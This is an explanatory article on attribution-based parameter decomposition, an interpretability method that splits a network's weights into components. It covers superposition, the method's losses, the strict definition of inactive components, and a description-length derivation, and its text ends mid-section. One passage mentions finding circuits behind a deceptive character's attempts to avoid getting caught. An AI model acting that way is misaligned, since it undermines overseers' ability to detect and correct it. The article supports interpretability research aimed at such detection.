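# Attribution-based parameter decomposition of neural networks

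## What the method decomposes and why it was proposed

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) is a method for splitting the weights of a trained neural network into parts, each of which should carry out one step of the algorithm the network has learned. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey developed APD at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and published it in January 2025. Most work in the field at that time took apart the signals that pass through a network rather than the weights that produce them.

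### Weights and the parameter vector

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers. A simple layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which gives one number for each of the layer's neurons, and then applies a nonlinear function to each number. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

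Many networks, including language models, also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer updates by adding its output. A late layer can use what an early layer added, so one computation can be split between, for example, the second layer and the seventh.

A network's parameter vector is a single list of the entries in all its weight matrices. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decomposed one small network whose two relevant matrices measure 50 by 1,000 and 1,000 by 50, for a total of 100,000 entries. Adding two parameter vectors of the same network entry by entry gives another full set of weights for it. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) looks for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to the weights of the network under study, called the target model. Each component has an entry for every weight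 in every layer, so it can hold a computation that runs across several layers and be zero everywhere else.

### Rank and singular values

Rank is APD's measure of how complicated a component is. The simplest matrix that does anything at all is an outer product, a column of numbers times a row of numbers. It measures its input along one direction (the row) and produces output along one direction (the column), and its rank is one. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. Take

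$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), and it responds to the sum of the two inputs. The second is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), and it responds to their difference. No single outer product equals $W$, so $W$ has rank two.

This split is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. The pieces' input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are their output directions. Each piece has a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that piece's input direction. Here $W$ turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so the singular values are 4 and 2. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values above zero.

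The SVD is only one way to cut up $W$. One could also cut it by columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

These pieces also have rank one. Which split is better depends on the data. If only one of the two inputs is ever nonzero at a time, the column split needs only one piece at a time, while the SVD needs both. The SVD also gives no more pieces than the rank of the matrix. A matrix with two rows and five columns therefore gives at most two pieces, even if the network uses each of the five columns for a separate purpose. Braun and colleagues say this is why the SVD could not recover the mechanisms of such a network, even in principle.

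### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor units

Researchers began with the obvious parts of a network, the ones its designers put there, such as neurons. But many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), a history of the field, traces the first such finding in deep artificial networks to 2016. Neuroscientists had known of similar behavior in brain cells, called mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998.

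Attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another, have the same problem. Researchers have found a head that does several jobs, and small models in which one job appears to be shared among several heads. Layers have the problem too, because the residual stream lets a representation build up over several of them. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey told the podcast host Daniel Filan that studying heads one at a time assumes that computations aren't spread across heads, although nothing fundamental stops a network from spreading them.

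The leading explanation for the neurons is superposition. A network can represent more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions. For example, five features fit into a plane if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. But the overlap causes interference. If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, measuring along the neighbouring first feature's direction gives about 0.31 instead of 0. A ReLU can remove this error if the network first subtracts 0.31, though a feature present at strength 1 then comes out at 0.69. If both of the first feature's neighbours are present and the first is absent, an error of 0.31 remains even after the subtraction. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present at a time.

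### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Sparse dictionary learning is the standard way to try to undo superposition, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It expands each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero number. Researchers then try to name each direction by looking at which inputs activate it.

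Braun and colleagues list several faults of this approach, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review them at length in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The rebuilt activations differ noticeably from the real ones. There also seems to be no canonical set of features, since dictionaries of different sizes produce different features, and larger ones tend to split a feature into finer ones. Even single directions do not look like basic units, since the one for Einstein lies close to others for physics, for German things and for famous people. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, reached this conclusion in a 2025 conference paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

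Mendel added a more theoretical objection in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024). If superposition fully explained how features are arranged, any set of nearly perpendicular directions would work, perhaps with some adjustment for features that occur together. But in language models, the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. A list of features with descriptions leaves out that order, and the autoencoder's matrix of directions explains it no better than the network's weights would. Sharkey told Filan his guess was that directions lie near each other because the network later does the same thing to them. Features related to German, for example, would be close together because a later German-related computation acts on them. If so, the explanation should be sought in the computations. Sharkey acknowledged that this might only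 move the problem, since the computations could have an unexplained geometry of their own.

Bilal Chughtai and Bushnaq, writing at Apollo Research weeks before APD appeared, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that the problem isn't limited to any particular tool. Activations reflect the structure of both the data and the network, and the two can't be separated using activations alone. Suppose a network sees blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The network represents each object with two active features, one for colour and one for shape. A sparse autoencoder with four directions can be sparser by using one direction for each kind of object, so that only one is active at a time. Its training objective favours that description, and a different sparsity penalty probably won't change this.

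The other example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate the square of a number. Only one direction in this ten-dimensional space affects the rest of the network, and the next weight matrix determines which one. That direction can't be identified from the activations alone, so decomposing them will probably produce a set of directions that doesn't include it.

These are thought experiments, though Chughtai and Bushnaq remark that the second would be easy to run. They do not show that weights are the best thing to study instead, and the same essay mentions methods that use the activations or gradients of several layers at once. The argument for studying weights is that they contain everything the network does, but there are far more of them than activations. One reader of the essay also objected that nobody can learn anything about safety from weights without knowing what the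 inputs represent. APD partly addresses this objection, since it runs the network on data to decide which parts of the weights belong together.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a small language model, credits activation-based methods with significant advances in understanding what networks represent. But it objects that these methods replace the network's computation with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to say what any given weight is doing or how to edit it.

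### Where the idea came from

Sharkey had done some of the early work on sparse autoencoders and grown dissatisfied with them. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he came up with the idea of splitting the weights into sparsely used directions and made the first suggestions for what to optimise. Bushnaq had worked on theory, asking with Mendel how many separate computations a network can hold at once. Hänni and Mendel (2024) had studied that question for circuits of logic gates in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*.

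In Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel showed how to pack $T$ small networks with $n$ weights each, of which only $k$ are active on a given input, into one large network with about $kTn$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. The large network's number of weights, rather than its number of neurons, therefore limits how many small networks fit. Suppose the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, while each small network has 10 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 10 numbers, and five small networks are active at a time. If every small network had its own neurons, 100 would fit. The packed version fits roughly 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

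The construction gives each small network its own random subspace of the residual stream. It also uses several neurons of the large network to represent each small-network neuron, so that averaging over them cancels most of the interference. Every weight matrix of the large network is then a sum of low-rank matrices, one per small network. This matters for APD because recovering the terms of that sum would recover the separate computations.

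Some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors in the original construction grew too fast from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) explains the problem and fixes it without changing the general conclusion much. A larger reservation is that the theory is about what weights can hold, so it provides little evidence about what training puts there. Bushnaq and Mendel themselves thought that real networks probably don't work exactly this way.

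APD is also related to older pruning and masking methods. In 1988 Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky used gradients to estimate which units of a network mattered and pruned the rest. Later researchers trained masks on a network's weights to isolate the part responsible for a given task. Such a mask can only keep, shrink or remove each weight, whereas APD can split a weight of 2 in the target model into 3 in one component and −1 in another. Some of the mask methods also needed a dataset for each task, so the researcher had to know beforehand which function to look for, while APD has to find the functions itself.

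### Three aims

Braun and colleagues set three requirements for a good decomposition:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the target model's weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the target model's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means few ranks and few weight matrices.

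Dropping any of the three criteria, faithfulness, minimality or simplicity, allows useless decompositions. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and minimal, since one component always suffices, but it explains nothing. Splitting the network into single neurons is also faithful and gives simple components, but it makes the description of what happens on any input needlessly long. A component that does well on all three criteria is a candidate for a "mechanism", the paper's term for a step in the network's learned algorithm.

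Braun and colleagues' recurring example is a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. In announcing the method, Apollo Research described the mechanism for such a fact as a query-key lookup, which matches something in the text and returns what is associated with it. The weights involved might be spread over many neurons in several layers, so studying one neuron or one layer would not reveal the whole mechanism. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space implements the fact. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output when the model is using the fact. If the text doesn't call for the fact, as with a text about tax law, ablating the vector (setting that part of the weights to zero) should leave the output unchanged. The example is hypothetical, and the networks in the 2025 paper are far too small to store such a fact.

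APD starts with random components and adjusts them by gradient descent until they add up to the target model's weights. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It then runs the network again with only the sum of the highest-scoring components and trains those components to reproduce the target model's output. At the same time, a penalty on the components in use pushes them toward lower rank.

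## Components that sum to the weights, and what makes one inactive

Write the target model as $f(x\mid\theta^*)$, where $x$ is an input and $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector, with $N$ entries. The parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$ have $N$ entries each, and faithfulness means that

$$\theta^*=\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c .$$

Random starting components don't satisfy this, so Braun and colleagues train them to reduce the faithfulness loss, the squared error summed over all the weights:

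$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\theta^*_i-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,i}\Big)^2 .$$

If a target weight is 2 and two components have 1.5 and 0.3 in that position, that position adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to the loss. APD trains on other losses at the same time, so the components sum only approximately to the target weights. The 2025 experiments do not decompose the biases, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. Braun and colleagues treat them as one extra component that is active on every input.

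The equation alone is a weak constraint, because one can choose any $C-1$ components and set the last one to make up the difference. The method therefore depends almost entirely on what it means for a component to be inactive.

Researchers who look for circuits, small parts of a network that carry out some task, also use the word "faithful". They call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the network's behaviour on that task. APD's criterion is stricter. Components that add up to the target model's weights behave exactly like the target when all of them are on, but components can also reproduce the target's behaviour without adding up to its weights. For example, a single neuron that computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$ gives the same output for every input whether its weights $(w_1, w_2)$ are $(1,2)$ or $(2,1)$. If the target has the weights $(1,2)$, components that add up to $(2,1)$ reproduce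 its behaviour perfectly but have a faithfulness loss of 2.

### Negative entries and masks

A component may hold a negative number where the target weight is positive. Braun and colleagues point out that the singular value decomposition (SVD) does this too. In the 2-by-2 matrix $W$ from the previous section, the top right weight is 1, and the SVD splits it into 2 and −1. The −1 belongs to the piece that responds to the difference between the inputs. When the inputs are equal, that piece outputs zero and its −1 takes nothing away from the result, so a single entry means little without the rest of its component.

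For whole components, Braun and colleagues suggest that a mechanism should lie between the full network and the zero vector, which does nothing. They take this to mean that the component is shorter than $\theta^*$ and points broadly the same way (a positive cosine similarity). The difference piece meets both conditions, despite its two negative entries. Its length is 2, against about 4.5 for $W$, and its cosine similarity with $W$ is about 0.45. APD doesn't train for this property directly.

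The same example shows how components differ from masks that multiply each weight by a number between 0 and 1. Dividing a component's entries by the target's weights gives the multipliers a mask would need to produce it. For the piece that responds to the sum of the inputs, the multipliers are 2/3 on the diagonal and 2 off it. For the difference piece, they are 1/3 and −1. A 0-to-1 mask can't produce either piece, because 2 and −1 are outside its range. Such masks tend to pick out parts that line up with individual weights or neurons, but gradient descent doesn't necessarily build a network's mechanisms that way.

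### Why reproducing the output is not enough

For a given input $x$, let $s_c(x)$ be 1 for the few components one selects and 0 for the rest. The selected components add up to a new parameter vector,

$$\kappa(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}s_c(x)P_c .$$

Under the obvious definition, here called the weak one, the unselected components are inactive if the network gives about the same output without them: $f(x\mid\kappa(x))\approx f(x\mid\theta^*)$.

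Braun and colleagues show that nonsense can satisfy this. Take a target model that can do many tasks. For each task, find an expert network of the same shape that does the task in its own way, unrelated to how the target does it. Use the experts' weights as $P_1,\dots,P_{C-1}$, and set

$$P_C=\theta^*-\sum_{c=1}^{C-1}P_c .$$

The components now sum exactly to the target's weights, and the expert for the relevant task is enough by itself on any input, so every other component is inactive under the weak definition. But the experts provide no information about the target model, and the leftover component $P_C$ is included only to make the sum equal the target's weights.

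In their 2026 language-model paper, Bushnaq and colleagues extend this by inventing a separate low-rank component for every input in the training data, again with one leftover component. The result is a lookup table that reproduces every training output but has no entry for a new input, and its entries can be made without looking inside the target model. APD's simplicity penalty doesn't exclude it either, because the entries are already simple and the penalty applies only to components in use. A leftover that is never in use can therefore have any rank without being penalized.

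The weak definition fails even in a network with one weight. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, and the weight, 2, is split into components of 2, 5 and −5. On an input of 1, the target network outputs 2, and so does the component 2 alone, so the 5 and the −5 are inactive by the weak definition. But removing only the −5 changes the output to 7, and removing only the 5 changes it to −3. Both components have large effects, which cancel when both are present, so removing them together leaves the output unchanged.

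### The strict definition

If a component really plays no part in an output, one should be able to turn it down by any amount, whatever one does with the other inactive components. Braun and colleagues put this in terms of ablation curves. Each component gets a multiplier $\gamma_c(x,t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1:

$$\gamma_c(x,0)=1,\qquad \gamma_c(x,1)=s_c(x),\qquad \kappa(x,t)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\gamma_c(x,t)P_c .$$

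At $t=0$ all components are on, and at $t=1$ only the active ones are. On the way a multiplier may fall at any pace but may not rise again, which is what makes the curve monotonic. The unselected components count as inactive only if

$$f(x\mid\kappa(x,t))\approx f(x\mid\theta^*)$$

at every point on every such curve.

Components count as inactive only if the output stays the same along every curve that switches them off. If the 5 and the −5 fade out in step, they cancel throughout and the output stays at 2, so testing only that curve would wrongly count them as inactive. If the −5 is switched off first, the output passes through 7. Both therefore count as active under the strict definition, and this decomposition needs three active components where a single component of 2 would do, so minimality favours the single component.

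Together the curves cover every setting in which the active components are fully on and each inactive one is anywhere between off and on. With 100 components and one active, there are $2^{99}$ settings (about $6\times10^{29}$) even if the other 99 can only be fully on or fully off, and the weak definition covers just one of them.

In the expert-network example, switching off only the leftover component leaves the sum of all the experts' weights, and there is no reason to expect that sum to do anything useful. Switching off a single irrelevant expert instead leaves the target's weights minus an arbitrary vector. The output will generally change in both cases, so the experts no longer qualify as inactive.

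In the lookup table, choosing the component amounts to choosing the answer. When a reader worried that learned masks might find mechanisms the model doesn't have, Apollo Research replied that the strict condition rules this out. The output has to stay the same all the way from having every component on to having only the active ones on, so the selection can't do any useful computing. The same discussion contrasts APD with mixture-of-experts models, in which a gate picks the subnetworks that run on each input. Running all the experts at once would probably break such a model, whereas all of APD's components can run together.

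Bushnaq and colleagues' main argument for the strict condition is that it also lets one combine explanations. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on one input and those in $S_2$ explain it on another. On the first input, any component in $S_2$ but not in $S_1$ is inactive, so leaving it on does not change the output. The same is true on the second input with the sets swapped, so the union of the two sets reproduces both outputs. In principle, one could keep adding inputs until the combined set explains a whole behaviour, such as closing brackets. The weak definition does not guarantee this, since components that work separately might interfere when combined.

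When components are redundant, the strict definition doesn't always determine which one is inactive. Suppose a network has two components, each equal to 1, and outputs their sum, capped at 1. Either component can be reduced to zero as long as the other stays on, so the definition allows one inactive component but doesn't determine which. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) discusses a related complication in which a network repairs itself, so that an output survives the loss of a component that normally helps produce it.

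The other case is a mechanism that is always active. One reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 work argued that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind a deceptive character's attempts to avoid getting caught, might be active on a large share of the text. The reply was that the method has trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all used at every position, but in theory can separate two that are each used at most positions, unless they are perfectly correlated.

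APD never trains on the strict condition directly, because checking every combination is infeasible. It estimates each component's effect from gradients, then tests only the setting in which just the selected components are on. This amounts to training on the weak condition, with the gradient estimates as a safeguard. The safeguard works in the one-weight example, where the estimated effects have sizes 2, 5 and 5. If APD may select only one component, it selects the 5 or the −5, gets the wrong output and adjusts the components. But estimating each component's effect separately is much weaker than checking every combination, and APD's successors train on partial ablations instead.

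### The assumption of parameter linearity

Braun and colleagues use the term "linear parameter decomposition" for any method that looks for components that approximately satisfy both the sum condition and the strict condition. APD was the first such method. Local loss landscape decomposition, which Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey published in 2025, is closely related but falls outside the class. It also looks for rarely used directions in parameter space, but, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, its directions have to reconstruct gradients for individual inputs and don't have to add up to the weights.

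All linear parameter decomposition methods rest on what Braun and colleagues call the assumption of parameter linearity: if a network has a definite set of mechanisms, its weights are, at least approximately, a sum of vectors that behave in this way. The outputs don't have to add up. Take a network with two layers and no ReLU, which computes $W_2W_1x$, and let mechanisms $A$ and $B$ each contribute to both matrices, so that $W_1=A_1+B_1$ and $W_2=A_2+B_2$. On an input that $B_1$ ignores, the output is

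$$W_2W_1x=A_2A_1x+B_2A_1x .$$

The last term is interference, in which $B$'s second layer acts on the output of $A$'s first layer. Mechanism $B$ is inactive on this input only if that term is close to zero. Parameter linearity therefore requires that mechanisms interfere little with one another, which may not be true of a given network.

The theoretical case for the assumption comes from the work on packing many small circuits into one network. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, each weight matrix of the large network (after the first layer) is

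$$W^l=\sum_t E^l_t\,w^l_t\,U^{l-1}_t ,$$

where $U$ reads circuit $t$'s activations out of the large network, $w$ holds the circuit's own weights, and $E$ writes the result back. If one collects circuit $t$'s terms from all the layers, one has a parameter component. The components add up to the weights by construction, and according to Braun and colleagues they should satisfy the strict condition up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition already causes in the network's outputs.

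This is decent support, but the construction assumes two things one would like to learn from it: that an inactive circuit has activations of zero, and that small disturbances don't activate it. *Rotations in Superposition*, an experiment with weights set by hand, found a regime where the framework works, with $T(d/D)^2$ below 0.004, where $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ the width of each and $D$ the width of the large network. Superposition also requires the circuits to have more neurons in total than the network has, so $Td$ must exceed $D$. Together, the two conditions require a network more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, which was hard to reach with networks small enough for a laptop.

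### Why mechanisms cannot outnumber parameters

Requiring components to sum to the weights need not be too restrictive, even though networks can represent far more features than they have dimensions, because computation is more limited than representation. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can run is limited by its number of weights, which grows only with the square of the width. The earlier construction by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues also stays within that limit, since a network of width $d$ emulates logic circuits of width about $d^{1.5}$, which is more than its number of neurons per layer but less than its $d^2$ weights.

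Every operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify, and a network can store those bits only in its parameters. Apollo Research concluded that a network can't have an "overcomplete basis of task vectors", meaning more independent mechanisms than parameters. If so, requiring the components to sum to the weights doesn't reduce expressiveness, and it makes it hard for a decomposition to include structure that the network doesn't have. Strictly speaking, the limit is on bits, so a 16-bit parameter could hold several tiny mechanisms, and Braun and colleagues state the cap only up to a constant factor. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also derives information-theoretic limits on how many features a given number of neurons can compute in parallel. It adds that later work found one of its proposed mechanisms in small networks trained in the usual way, which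 is some evidence that training can produce such constructions.

### What would show the assumption to be false

The networks in the theory don't satisfy the strict definition if one takes "every curve" literally. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each push an output up or down by 0.001 at random. The total is typically about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. But if one removes exactly the circuits that push downwards, the remaining 5,000 or so add up to about 5. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this problem and conclude that complete robustness is too much to ask. They would rather exclude sets of ablations that change the output on many inputs, and tolerate sets that exploit the noise on one particular input. They admit that they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

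With that allowance, parameter linearity would be false of a real network if no way of splitting its weights left most components inactive on most inputs. For every split, either nearly all the components would have to stay active, or removing the supposedly inactive ones would change the output on many inputs. A single failed decomposition can't establish this, because training may have missed a better split. A clearer refutation would be a network whose mechanisms researchers already knew from another source, but whose weights didn't split this way.

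Braun and colleagues report that the assumption approximately holds in all the small networks they studied, and they checked one of them by removing inactive components in random combinations. They say that whether it holds in larger networks is an empirical question. The best evidence so far is mixed and comes from Bushnaq and colleagues' 67-million-parameter language model. Only about 2% of the rank-one pieces in use were needed at an average position in a text. Randomly ablating parts of the others raised the model's prediction loss noticeably but not severely, from 2.71 to 2.84.

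The results were worse for ablations chosen to do damage. An optimiser searched for the most damaging set of ablations to apply to 128 texts at once, ablating only components that the method had marked as unimportant. The divergence from the original model's predictions (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Since the same ablations had to work on all the texts, noise peculiar to one text is unlikely to explain this. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much more robust decompositions are achievable, in which case the fault lies with the training and not with the assumption. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that the same method gives uninterpretable decompositions in larger models, which could also be due to either the training or the assumption.

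## Description length and the penalty on rank

Minimality and simplicity conflict. Splitting a component makes the pieces simpler, but the network may then need more of them on each input. Braun and colleagues weigh the two against each other by measuring both in bits, based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of it.

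Grünwald (2004) illustrates the trade-off by fitting a curve to points. A straight line is simple but may fit the points poorly. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ passes through all $n$ points but also fits their noise. Neither extreme predicts new points well.

We can choose between the curves by counting the bits needed to send the labels in a message. *An Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2024) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same inputs. Suppose only Alice has the labels, and she sends them to Bob as a curve followed by each label's distance from it. A more complicated curve takes more bits to send, but the distances are smaller and so take fewer bits. The best curve is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

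*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. Training an autoencoder only for accuracy and sparsity favours an extremely long list of directions, with very few active at a time. Counting bits penalizes longer lists, because identifying an active direction takes about 10 bits in a list of 1,000 and about 20 bits in a list of a million.

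In APD, the message describes the network's weights. For a given input, it lists the components that affect the network's output and how strongly each one affects it.

### From a list of attributions to a loss

Suppose first that every component is a single rank-one matrix in one layer. Let $A_c(x)$ be the attribution of component $c$, an estimate of how much ablating the component would change the output on input $x$. Writing down one attribution takes $\alpha$ bits, where $\alpha$ depends on the desired precision.

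A dense code lists the attributions of all $C$ components in order, including the zeros, and takes $C\alpha$ bits. A sparse code lists only those that aren't zero. Each entry then also needs an index to say which component it belongs to, and an index takes $\log_2 C$ bits. Let $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ be 1 if the attribution is nonzero and 0 otherwise. The length of the sparse code in bits is then

$$(\log_2 C+\alpha)\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0 .$$

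When $C=100$ and $\alpha=8$, an index takes 6.64 bits, so an entry takes 14.64 bits. If three components are active, the sparse code needs about 44 bits and the dense code needs 800. The sparse code is shorter when at most 54 components are active.

Real mechanisms may have a higher rank and extend over several layers. Braun and colleagues treat a rank-two component as two rank-one pieces that are always active together. As separate components, the two pieces would take two indices and two attributions, or 29.3 bits. As one component they share an index, which brings the cost down to 22.6 bits. In general, an active component costs one index plus $\alpha$ bits for every rank it has in any weight matrix:

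$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\|A_c(x)\|_0\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\log_2 C\underbrace{\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\underbrace{\sum_{c}\|A_c(x)\|_0\sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})}_{\text{simplicity}} .$$

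The minimality term counts the active components, and the simplicity term sums their ranks. Three active components with total ranks of 1, 1 and 4 have a description length of $3\times6.64+6\times8\approx68$ bits.

The message leaves out the components, which Bob would need to interpret the indices. Bushnaq and colleagues use almost the same formula in their 2026 paper to group rank-one pieces after training. They explain that the sender transmits the list of components only once, so its share of the total message length becomes negligible if the dataset is large enough.

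Nothing so far makes the components add up to the target model's weights, so Braun and colleagues add the faithfulness loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}} .$$

The coefficient $\beta$ replaces $\log_2 C$, so the number of components no longer determines the coefficient's value. The faithfulness loss isn't measured in bits, and the derivation doesn't show how to convert it to bits.

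### When two pieces become one component

The formula determines when APD should treat two rank-one pieces as one mechanism. Suppose each piece is active on $n$ inputs and both are active on $m$ of these. As separate components they cost $2n(\log_2 C+\alpha)$ bits in total. A merged component is active whenever either piece is, which happens on $2n-m$ inputs, and it costs $\log_2 C+2\alpha$ bits each time. The difference is

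$$\text{merged}-\text{separate}=2(n-m)\,\alpha-m\log_2 C .$$

With $C=100$ and $\alpha=8$, merging saves an index (6.64 bits) on every input where both pieces are active. On every input where only one is active, it costs 8 bits, because the message must also describe the piece that has nothing to do. Merging pays if

$$\frac{m}{n}>\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+\log_2 C}=\frac{16}{22.64}\approx 0.71 .$$

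So the pieces should become one component if each is active on more than about 71% of the inputs that activate the other. Suppose each is active on 100 inputs. If they share 80 of them, merging saves 532 bits and costs 320. If they share 60, it saves 399 and costs 640. (This leaves $C$ at 100. Merging would really reduce it to 99, but that shortens an index by only about 0.014 bits.)

A larger $\alpha$ makes merging harder, raising the threshold from 23% at $\alpha=1$ to 91% at $\alpha=32$. More components make merging easier because indices get longer. With 10,000 components and $\alpha=8$, the threshold falls to 55%. $\alpha$ was originally the precision of an attribution, but in practice it sets the resolution of the decomposition.

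At $\alpha=0$, rank adds nothing to the description length. Merging components then never lengthens the description, so everything ends up in one component, the target model's parameter vector. Braun and colleagues say that all components become rank one as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Strictly speaking, merging two components that are active on exactly the same inputs still removes an index from the description, however large $\alpha$ is, but the share of the total length this saves approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows.

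Between these limits, the formula allows for mechanisms that need several dimensions. Sharkey's example was the circle of weekdays in language models. Seven separate directions can describe it, but a single two-dimensional object is more succinct, and Sharkey wanted APD to be able to find the operations on such an object without splitting them up.

The formula can also merge things that a person would keep apart. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer, which are both in use whenever someone is driving. Describing them together takes no more machinery than describing them separately, and it uses one fewer component. Sharkey replied that the answer depends on what one wants the car to do. If the aim is to reach a destination and the driver ignores the speedometer, one can ablate it without changing the journey. An engine and its brakes are easier to tell apart, because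 a driver doesn't always brake. Filan concluded, and Sharkey agreed, that APD needs a wide range of inputs, because otherwise it may merge mechanisms that other inputs would have separated.

### An objection to the rank factor

A weak step in the coding argument is the claim that an attribution takes more bits to store as the component's rank grows. A reader questioned this in the comments on Apollo Research's forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*. APD computes one attribution per component, and storing that number takes $\alpha$ bits whatever the component's rank, so a rank-two component should take $\log_2 C+\alpha$ bits, not $\log_2 C+2\alpha$.

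If that is right, rank disappears from the formula. A merged component would take 14.64 bits on each input where either piece is active, and separate components would take 14.64 bits for each active piece. Merging could never increase the description length, so the network would collapse into one component, just as at $\alpha=0$. The reader didn't think the loss itself was wrong. One could still penalise rank as a natural measure of simplicity, but that would be a separate assumption and would make the theory somewhat less unified.

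Bushnaq answered that the attribution of every rank-one piece is meant to be encoded separately. Computing a component's attribution does involve adding up those of its pieces, but nothing in APD requires storing the pieces' attributions. He conceded that this part of the mathematics was "kind of unsatisfying". If Bob computes the attributions and sends them to Alice, he could add them up first, because she needs only the sums to know which components to switch on. Sending them separately makes sense only if Alice has another use for them. Bushnaq suggested that she might be studying the causes of the network's output and want a short summary that takes little work to unpack. The reader still felt that shortening a list of attributions shouldn't constrain the components.

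The 2026 paper gives a better reason for the rank factor, one that doesn't rely on attributions. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two kinds of recipient. One receives descriptions for a whole dataset, along with the full list of components, and so needs only the indices of the active components for each input. The other receives the description of a single input and has no list, so the sender must include the active components' weights. A component of rank two takes twice as many numbers to describe as one of rank one. In this version, $\alpha$ expresses how much one cares about short explanations of single inputs, compared with explanations that reuse the same components across many inputs.

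This repairs the argument for matrices of equal size, but it is only approximate when the sizes differ, because a rank-one piece takes one number for each row and one for each column. In the language model of the 2026 paper, a rank-one piece takes 3,840 numbers in a 768-by-3,072 matrix and 1,536 in a 768-by-768 matrix, yet both count as one rank.

Rank can also miss complexity altogether. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms write to the same output direction $u$ but read from different input directions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Their sum is

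$$uv_1^\top+uv_2^\top=u(v_1+v_2)^\top ,$$

which still has rank one, so the penalty on rank gives no reason to keep them apart. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical construction in which 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of width 21. The circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore stop at eight components and look perfectly simple. They also saw signs of this in practice, where some rank-one pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming signal was strongly positive or strongly negative.

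### Why count per input, and why settings remain

Filan asked Sharkey why APD minimises the number of components used on each input rather than the total number. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, APD counts three for each input, although the decomposition has six.

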